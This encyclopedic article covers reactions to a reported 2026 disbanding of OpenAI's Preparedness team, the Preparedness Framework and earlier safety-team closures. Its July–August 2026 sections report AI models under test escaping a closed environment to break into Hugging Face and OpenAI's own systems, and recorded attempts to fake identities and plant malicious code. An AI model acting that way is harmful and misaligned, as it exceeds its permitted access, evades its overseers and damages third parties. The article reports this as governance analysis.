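# Reactions to the August 2026 report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

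## What OpenAI's Preparedness team did

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." People argued about the report because the team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe, and because the news came weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI models under test escaped their test environment and broke into another AI company's systems.

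### The team and its heads

OpenAI announced the team in October 2023, with Aleksander Mądry, a machine-learning professor at MIT, as its head. The team would measure what the company's most advanced ("frontier") models can do and run internal red teaming, in which staff deliberately try to make a model do harm. It covered catastrophic risks in four areas: persuasion tailored to an individual; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and gather the resources to keep running. The team was also assigned to write a Risk-Informed Development Policy, which OpenAI published two months later as the Preparedness Framework.

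Preparedness was always just one part of OpenAI's safety staff. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that the Preparedness team identified, forecast and quantified dangerous capabilities. Safety and alignment researchers worked on making models reliable and responsive to human intent, and platform safety teams wrote and enforced the usage policies. But Preparedness was the company's main public representative on catastrophic risk. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) told a US Senate forum that OpenAI was driving its work on catastrophic risk through the team.

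In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to other research, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, then stepped down in 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from its rival Anthropic to lead the team. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that Scandinaro was by far the best candidate he had met for the job, that the company would soon be working with extremely powerful models, and that he would sleep better because of the hire. If the Financial Times is right, Scandinaro ran the team for about five months.

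### The framework of December 2023

Under the first version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would grade each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and "model autonomy". It would grade each model once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its grades with safeguards were medium or below in all four areas, and could continue developing it only if they were high or below.

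A model graded high or critical without safeguards also needed tighter security against theft. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, approved of the separate thresholds for release and further training.

In this version, OpenAI named the Preparedness team and assigned it the "on-the-ground work" of research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting. The team was also to send regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group, a new internal body with members from across the company.

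### The framework of April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, kept two thresholds, High and Critical. It dropped the low and medium grades, which OpenAI wrote had played no part in how it ran the process. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it opens an unprecedented new kind of route. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

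OpenAI applies the thresholds to tracked categories, the kinds of risk it commits to measure. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories met these criteria.

| Tracked category | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic training real help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat with no human involved |
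| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws across many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and runs novel attacks from a one-line goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Achieves recursive self-improvement, for instance by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for months on end |

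At the High level, OpenAI must have security controls during development and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. At the Critical level, the safeguards must also be in place during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI also placed five "research categories" in a lower tier, which it studies without the obligations that apply to the tracked categories. They include autonomous replication, nuclear and radiological threats, and sandbagging, where a model performs differently in tests than in real use.

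OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that much of the remedy had to come from society. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive to me". He pointed to the old Critical level for persuasion, which described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting on a belief against their own interests, and argued that needing society's help did not relieve OpenAI of responsibility.

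His objection looks strong against the severity test, because a model with that power could plausibly do damage on the scale OpenAI has in mind. It is weaker against the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable, since most harm from persuasion builds up slowly. OpenAI later returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets Californian and European legal requirements. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk alongside cyber offence and loss of control.

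Other criticism concerned how binding the new text was. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called it "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". It credited OpenAI with taking seriously the risk from misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their makers did not intend) inside the company, but objected that OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that a safeguard works. That is a fair reading, because "sufficiently minimize" has no number attached and whoever makes the judgement must decide what it means. OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that OpenAI announced the change, stayed more protective than the competitor, and did not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

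### The rules in force in August 2026

OpenAI had not published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by the time of the reported disbanding. When it introduced the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI was still only planning a revision ("We will evolve our Preparedness Framework"). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewrite was still in progress. The April 2025 rules therefore applied throughout August.

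In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Two months later its models were nearing the High threshold for biology. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and in August it had one that might be Critical.

### One model, step by step

That model was Astra, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. It is a good example of the procedure, but the decisions on Astra were made in August and September 2026, after the date the Financial Times gives for the end of the Preparedness team. The case therefore shows what the rules require, but not who did the work. The account below of the team's role is based on OpenAI's descriptions from 2023 to 2025.

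1. Staff test the model. They use a version that hardly ever refuses a request and give it the best available tools, so as to see what a determined attacker could get out of it. Automated tests come first, and slower "deep dives" with human experts can follow. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Because the model might have met those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led trial it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. Testing of this kind was the core of the Preparedness team's work.

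2. The results go into a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group compares them with the threshold. The automated tests have pass marks fixed in advance, but these only indicate an answer, and the group weighs all the evidence. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company's position was that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached it. The team's part here was to supply the evidence and a recommendation. The finding belonged to the Safety Advisory Group.

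3. Staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the risk left over. For cybersecurity there are two main routes to cover, a malicious user and a model that acts on its own. Against the first, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Against the second, it set traps in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The team shared in this step: TNW describes it as designing ways to contain the risks as well as finding them, though the 2025 framework does not assign the report to any named group.

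4. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. The team had no vote as a team.

5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks, makes the decision and accepts whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, as its *Safety overview* (2026) records, after announcing that only a small group of testers would at first get its advanced cybersecurity functions.

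6. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees all this. It can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The team carried out the first step, provided input for the second and took part in the third. It could not block a release, but it controlled the evidence, which matters a good deal when the people deciding know a model mostly from the reports they receive. In its posts of 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI used "we" for every judgement about Astra and named neither the team nor the Safety Advisory Group. TNW noted that the company had not said who made the August decision.

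In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Astra reached that level before the update, so OpenAI judged it under the old text, which required the company to halt development until a Critical standard existed. OpenAI took narrower steps. It paused the work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements, kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. The new requirements were arguably the missing standard, but OpenAI had not written them into the framework, so outsiders had no fixed text to check them against.

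### The team, the framework and the advisory group

The Preparedness team is a group of staff, the Preparedness Framework is a document, and the Safety Advisory Group is a committee. Any one of them can change while the other two stay the same. OpenAI's leadership appoints the committee's chair and appoints its members for a year at a time.

The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigned the testing to the Preparedness team by name, so breaking up the team would have put OpenAI in conflict with its own rules. The 2025 version assigns the testing to "our team" and never mentions a Preparedness team, so OpenAI could divide the work among several groups and still comply, provided the reports kept reaching the Safety Advisory Group. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team and announced that it would revise the framework.

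## Safety teams OpenAI dissolved from May 2024 to February 2026

By August 2026 OpenAI had dissolved three other teams whose work concerned the risks or the purpose of advanced AI: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment by February 2026. The basic facts of these cases are firmer than those of the reported Preparedness disbanding, because OpenAI confirmed that it had broken up Superalignment and Mission Alignment, and the head of AGI Readiness announced the end of that team himself. People argued about why OpenAI dissolved the teams and whether their work would continue elsewhere in the company.

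### Superalignment

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human). Existing methods of alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) depend on humans judging what the model does. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that people could not reliably judge a system much smarter than themselves, so those methods would stop working.

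The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then run it on a very large scale. The team would first develop a way to train such a system, using AI to help people evaluate other AI. It would then automatically search the trained system for bad behaviour and signs of problems in its internal workings. Finally, it would test its methods by deliberately training some misaligned models and checking whether the methods caught them.

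Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power needed to train and run models. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reports that Leike called this "not a small amount" and wrote that most of the earlier alignment team had joined the new one.

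The pledge covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would not grow as the company bought more chips. OpenAI pledged it to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not to the Superalignment team alone, and expected "many teams to contribute". Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, said in 2024 that the amount might be quite small by 2027 and that he was confused about why people thought it was a big commitment.

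#### The resignations

In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to fire Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever said he regretted his part. Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o, that he was leaving. In a warm farewell, he wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.) Leike wrote only "I resigned" when he announced his departure.

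Leike explained his departure on 17 May, the day after his last day at work, in a series of posts on X that Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024) reprints in full. He thanked his colleagues and called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, "until we finally reached ...". He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort getting ready for the next generations of models, by working on security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, resistance to attack, alignment, confidentiality and effects on society. These areas went well beyond his own team's work and included the Preparedness team's.

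He wrote about Superalignment: "Over the past few months my team has been sailing against the wind." He said the team had sometimes struggled for compute and the research was getting harder to do. In the line that people quoted most, he wrote that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny ...". He did not mention Altman, but he asked OpenAI to become "a safety-first AGI company" and told its employees that he was counting on them.

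Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into broader research, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI confirmed this and told reporters that it had started dissolving the team and moving its members to other projects weeks earlier, according to Gulf News (2024). Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, gives a different order of events, in which OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members only after Leike resigned that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. If OpenAI's version is right, it began dissolving the team while both leaders were still employed, so the team's end cannot simply have been a result of their leaving.

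#### The missing computing power

Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set each team's allocation every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity in between, but leadership routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. Five of the sources said the problem getting compute grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while one said it had existed from the start. A member of the team separately told TechCrunch that leadership had often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised amount.

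Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One source said it could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken the pledge in May 2024, ten months after making it. The evidence that the team received too little computing power is therefore stronger than the evidence that OpenAI broke the literal pledge. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, so it did not offer this defence itself. Because the pledge was fixed at 2023 levels, it became easier to keep as OpenAI added chips.

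Kahn's sources all spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. At the time, OpenAI had departing employees sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and the paperwork threatened those who refused with the loss of shares they had already earned. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed this in the same week. Altman said that he was "genuinely embarrassed", that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Until then, outsiders could learn very little about a departing employee's views from a polite or silent exit, including Sutskever's.

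#### The company's answer and the public argument

Altman first replied to Leike, "He's right we have a lot more to do," and promised a longer post. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published it on 18 May and did not mention the 20%. They wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks, had laid the foundations for releasing models safely, and now needed to raise its safety work to "match the stakes of each new model", which they said it was doing through the Preparedness Framework. They did not yet know when future systems would meet their safety bar for release, and wrote that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

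Mowshowitz found nothing new in the post, and *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024), a running timeline of the events, similarly says, "It doesn't really say anything." That is a fair description of how the post answered Leike's complaints, but Kahn saw in it a shift from theoretical work on future systems to testing the models OpenAI was then developing. Such testing was the Preparedness team's job, so the post made the company's case for safety depend more heavily on that team. The emphasis on testing also invited comparison with OpenAI's recent practice, since Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, repeated a report that staff had been given nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch.

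Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, made the fullest public criticism in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024). He thought it implausible that OpenAI had solved the problem, or had found that it could never build anything so dangerous, and that the team's leaders were just protecting their positions. Sutskever and Leike, he argued, could easily have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable. Even if people inside OpenAI had come to disagree about the risk in good faith, he wrote, closing the team ten months after calling the danger existential was "wildly irresponsible". He concluded that OpenAI had either given up on safety for profit or had never meant what it said about the risk.

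Salib's argument is stronger on the second point than on the first. He counts Sutskever among the experts who left because they remained alarmed, but Sutskever's own statement expressed confidence in OpenAI, although the exit agreements may make it less reliable as evidence. Salib also doesn't consider that the research may have continued in other teams. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a severe critic of the company, said some of those who stayed were allowed to work on similar projects.

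Others were less troubled, for different reasons. The posts that Mowshowitz collected include one by Colin Fraser, a sceptic about highly capable AI, who doubted that OpenAI could afford basic research into "ill-defined science fiction scenarios". A poster named Mason called the affair "a nothingburger", arguing that people who truly expected catastrophe would have broken their agreements and spoken out. Leike did speak out the next day. Timothy Lee, who said he did not worry about existential risk, still wanted Altman to say whether he had changed his mind about the danger or only about the team. Thane Ruthenis thought the departures were good news because, in his view, Superalignment had been "safety-washing" all along and now everyone could see it.

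Google and Meta had also dispersed safety teams, and Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) summarised the companies' argument that safety work does more good when spread throughout a company than when confined to a separate team. Critics answered that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. Superalignment does not clearly support either side. It was a dedicated team headed by the chief scientist, yet by most accounts it could not get its chips. Kahn's sources thought that Sutskever had been the only member with enough standing to win the argument for chips, and that he played no part in running the team after November 2023.

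Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company to build safe superintelligence. Later in May, OpenAI set up a safety and security committee to advise on critical decisions across its projects.

### The departures of 2024 and Kokotajlo's count

The two leaders were part of a longer list. Mowshowitz counted seven safety researchers who had gone in the six months to May 2024, adapting a list by the journalist Shakeel Hashim. Besides Sutskever and Leike they were:

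- William Saunders, who resigned from Superalignment in February and, when asked why, answered "no comment".
- Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI fired in April for allegedly leaking confidential information.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and quit in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He gave up shares that made up 85% of his family's net worth so as not to sign the exit agreement.
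- Ryan Lowe, who gave no reason beyond having other projects.

Only some of these people left in protest, then, and two did not choose to leave at all.

In August, Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at the company remained. This was his own count, not a figure from company records. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 and still had friends doing safety work there, but he had left four months earlier. Goldman's article doesn't list the 30 people or explain who counted as one of them. It does name eight people who left, in addition to the seven on the May list: the co-founder John Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. The total of fifteen is close to the fourteen departures that Kokotajlo's figures imply, so his estimate looks about right,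 though including or excluding even one person makes a noticeable difference to a count this small.

Kokotajlo said that he could not speak for everyone and that the exits were not coordinated. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. His own explanation was that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready to handle it. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say over what they could publish. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. Goldman also noted that prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought the concern about AI as a threat to humanity was overhyped.

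The figure changed as others repeated it. Goldman's headline put the departures at "nearly half" of AGI safety staff. By October, Meyer wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, but that much wider group included the many people who worked on the safety of existing products. Obsolete's *End of an Era* (2024) gave the figure as "more than half" of those focused on AGI safety.

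### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years. He had led its Policy Research team, which started the company's programme of outside red teaming and led the work on its first system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. He then led the AGI Readiness team, and his job was to advise OpenAI's executives and board. The team worked on whether OpenAI was ready to manage increasingly powerful AI, and whether the rest of the world was ready to do so, including by regulating OpenAI.

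In his farewell, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), Brundage announced that the team was ending. He gave three reasons for leaving and declined to rank them.

The first was time and freedom to publish. OpenAI had become so prominent, and people reviewed its output from so many angles, that he could not publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much". His account partly supports what Kokotajlo had said about publishing two months earlier, though it is much milder and comes from someone on better terms with the company.

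His second reason was independence. He wrote that people are right to question policy ideas that come from industry, and that he wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased. His third reason was that he had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were, and he expected to be more effective working on the world's readiness from outside the company.

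Neither of those last two is a complaint against OpenAI, and much of the rest of the post is friendly. He advised most people who had the chance to work at OpenAI to take it, and said he was excited to see the company invest more in safety culture. OpenAI had offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his new research, and he was still deciding whether accepting would compromise his independence.

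He nonetheless said that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He also said that being unready in 2024 did not mean being off track to be ready in time, which would depend on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems were.

OpenAI moved the team's economists under Ronnie Chatterji, its new chief economist, and spread the rest across other teams. Brundage was working with Joshua Achiam to hand some projects over to a new team, Mission Alignment. In the statement Meyer quotes, the spokesperson discussed only Brundage and gave no reason for breaking up the team. The spokesperson said that Brundage's plan would let him "have an impact on a wider scale" and that the company was excited to learn from his work.

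Some readers looked for harsher criticism behind Brundage's courteous message. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge who had often worked with Brundage, called his departure the "end of an era". Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, took it as another sign that OpenAI "as we knew it, is dead". He noted that OpenAI was then reportedly trying to restructure as a for-profit company, and suggested that Brundage might have held back his criticism to avoid discouraging other safety-minded people from working there. He also said it was "completely possible" that Brundage had few grievances. Meyer's more ordinary theory was that OpenAI had hired senior people above Brundage and gradually taken away parts of his job, ending with the economics unit.

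Meyer's theory at least rests on changes that anyone could check. Lovely's is hard to test, because Brundage would have written much the same post whether he was content or just being tactful. Brundage did warn in his message to colleagues that OpenAI would not make the right decisions "if we succumb to groupthink", and he said that speaking up was an obligation.

### Mission Alignment

The mission alignment team, which took over some of his projects, lasted about sixteen months. Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI since 2017, would become head of mission alignment. The name refers to OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Murati, McGrew and another research leader, Barret Zoph, announced the same day that they were leaving.

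Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* (2026) first reported, on 11 February 2026, that OpenAI had closed the team "in recent weeks" and transferred its seven employees to other teams, and that Achiam would become the company's "chief futurist". In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* (2026), published the same day in OpenAI's policy newsletter, Achiam wrote that he would be "studying how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond" with the physicist Jason Pruet. He mentioned his old title but did not say that the team had been closed.

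OpenAI attributed the change to the routine reorganisations that happen in a fast-moving company. According to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* (2026), a spokesperson said the team's members had moved to different roles doing similar work but did not say which roles, so the claim is hard to check from outside.

Sources differ on whether the mission alignment team was a safety team. OpenAI called it "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission", and OpenAI's (2026) biography of Achiam for a public talk describes him as helping the organisation with "defining and evangelizing the mission". Data Phoenix wrote that the team was also meant to keep the company's internal workings consistent with the mission. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team* (Panda, 2026) instead described a unit formed to keep OpenAI's models safe and aligned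 with human values, and called its closure the second time OpenAI had disbanded "a core safety-focused unit". Çıtak's (2026) headline also described the team as "responsible for AGI mission safety".

OpenAI had an interest in making the team sound minor after closing it, but Platformer's account of a team created to promote the mission is close to the company's. The description of the team as a model-safety unit probably comes partly from the word "alignment", which has a different meaning in AI research than in a company's talk about its mission. The best reason to think the team did more than communications is that it inherited AGI Readiness projects. Panda and Data Phoenix both counted Superalignment as the only precedent and left out AGI Readiness.

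The reaction was milder than in May 2024. Nobody publicly resigned over the change, and Panda's sharpest remark was that it showed how rapidly OpenAI's priorities were evolving. Achiam held the new post for about six months at most. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that he had left the company by 14 August 2026.

### The three cases compared

None of these teams tested models for catastrophic risk before release, as the Preparedness team did. Superalignment did research on future systems, AGI Readiness gave advice, and Mission Alignment, according to OpenAI, mostly explained the company's purpose. Their closures are therefore better precedents for how OpenAI closes a team than for what happens to its model testing afterwards.

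| | Superalignment | AGI Readiness | Mission Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | July 2023 | Date not given; Brundage led it after Policy Research | September 2024 |
| Remit | Find ways to control AI much smarter than humans | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Explain and promote OpenAI's mission, inside and outside the company |
| Source of the news | Bloomberg, May 2024; OpenAI confirmed it | Brundage's own farewell, October 2024 | Platformer, February 2026; OpenAI confirmed it |
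| Fate of the head | Sutskever and Leike resigned, Leike in protest | Brundage resigned to do independent policy work | Achiam became chief futurist, and had left by August 2026 |
| Fate of the work | Staff moved to other research teams, some on similar projects | Economists moved to the chief economist, others to various teams, some projects to Mission Alignment | Seven staff moved to other teams, for similar work according to OpenAI |
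| Company explanation | Integrating members into other projects and research | None for the team; praise for Brundage's plans | Routine reorganisation |

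## July and August 2026: the reported disbanding and OpenAI's denial

In August 2026, OpenAI denied the Financial Times' report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, and two outlets that had repeated the story added corrections. By contrast, OpenAI had confirmed the closures of its Superalignment and Mission Alignment teams soon after the press reported them. In the weeks before the Financial Times' report, OpenAI had changed who managed its safety work, disclosed that its models had hacked another company, and slowed work on its next model.

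### Safety merges with research, 10 July

Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* dates the Wired story to Friday 10 July, and other outlets picked it up the next day. Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), his work covered model alignment, rule-based reward systems, and the company's preparedness evaluations. His job therefore included at least some of the testing for dangerous capabilities, although the Preparedness team had its own head.

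Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, a vice president who also headed alignment. Glaese received the new title of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent replacement. Stan noted that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

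Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* quotes Chen's explanation that OpenAI was training models much faster, that the time between releases had shrunk, and that the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also told Wired that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models, products and launches. A spokesperson gave Business Insider a related reason, which the Chinese technology site IT Home summarised on 14 July: good safety decisions require understanding what a model can do, and good research decisions require understanding the possible harms.

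These are sensible reasons for safety staff and researchers to work closely together, but weaker reasons for giving them the same boss, because a manager who has to deliver research results may find it harder to accept a safety finding that delays them. Gizmodo raised the possibility that OpenAI was trimming safety procedures to release products faster, but said there was no direct evidence of this.

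The merger did not by itself end the Preparedness team. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, who had held the post since February.

### The Hugging Face incident, 21 July

Hugging Face runs a large online repository where people share AI models and datasets. In mid-July it announced that an autonomous AI agent (software that carries out many-step tasks without a person directing each step) had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agent had been running on OpenAI's models.

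*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing how good several models were at hacking, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable unreleased model. The models were supposed to stay in a closed environment with limited internet access, but they escaped onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said they were trying to solve the problem the test had set them. It called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and pledged to support a joint investigation. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wrote that his company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated.

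Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, published on 10 August, reported that, besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had breached OpenAI's own internal systems during testing. Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, told Axios that OpenAI's researchers were worried because the problem had apparently gone on longer and spread further than they first thought.

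Some later descriptions of the incident are less reliable. TNW, in its article on the Preparedness team, wrote that the models had coordinated for months, faked identities and planted malware. According to Axios, attempts to create fake identities and insert malicious code occurred in a different set of tests, in which the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of those actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. TNW seems to have combined the two episodes. It also wrote that OpenAI disclosed the breakout at Black Hat, a security conference in early August, but OpenAI had published its account about two weeks earlier.

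The incident made the later news about the Preparedness team more alarming, since testing models for hacking ability was part of its job. TNW wrote that the team existed to anticipate this kind of event. But neither Fatimah nor Axios identifies the group that ran the test. If the Preparedness team ran it, the escape was partly a failure of its own precautions, and OpenAI would have had an ordinary reason to change how the team worked. If another group ran it, the incident looks more like an argument for giving the Preparedness team more authority over testing.

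OpenAI described its immediate response only on 18 August, in its post on pacing model development. It had first stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

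OpenAI also acknowledged that before the incident it had concentrated its monitoring on the uses of its models that it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every training run or every other use in which a model had access to tools. The Preparedness team indisputably had a head and a remit at the time, so having a team devoted to catastrophic risk had not been enough to close this gap.

### The end of July and the Astra pause

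The Financial Times placed the reported disbanding at the end of July, at most ten days after OpenAI's disclosure. The outlets that relayed the report do not give an exact day. OpenAI did not publicly announce a change to the team at the time, and the report came out about two weeks later, after other news from the company.

The biggest piece of that news was about Astra, the model OpenAI released in September. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day, first to Axios and then in its own post. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. It also said it would have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. OpenAI said Astra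 had played no part in the Hugging Face incident.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading AI lab to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily shared its plans with the administration. Work that met the new requirements could continue during the pause, and Axios reported on 10 August that OpenAI still intended to release the model.

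The two-week training pause and the Astra pause overlapped but had different causes. OpenAI paused training because models had escaped from a test, and restricted work on Astra because of how well Astra did in tests. The two are easy to confuse because the two-week pause also covered some Astra training.

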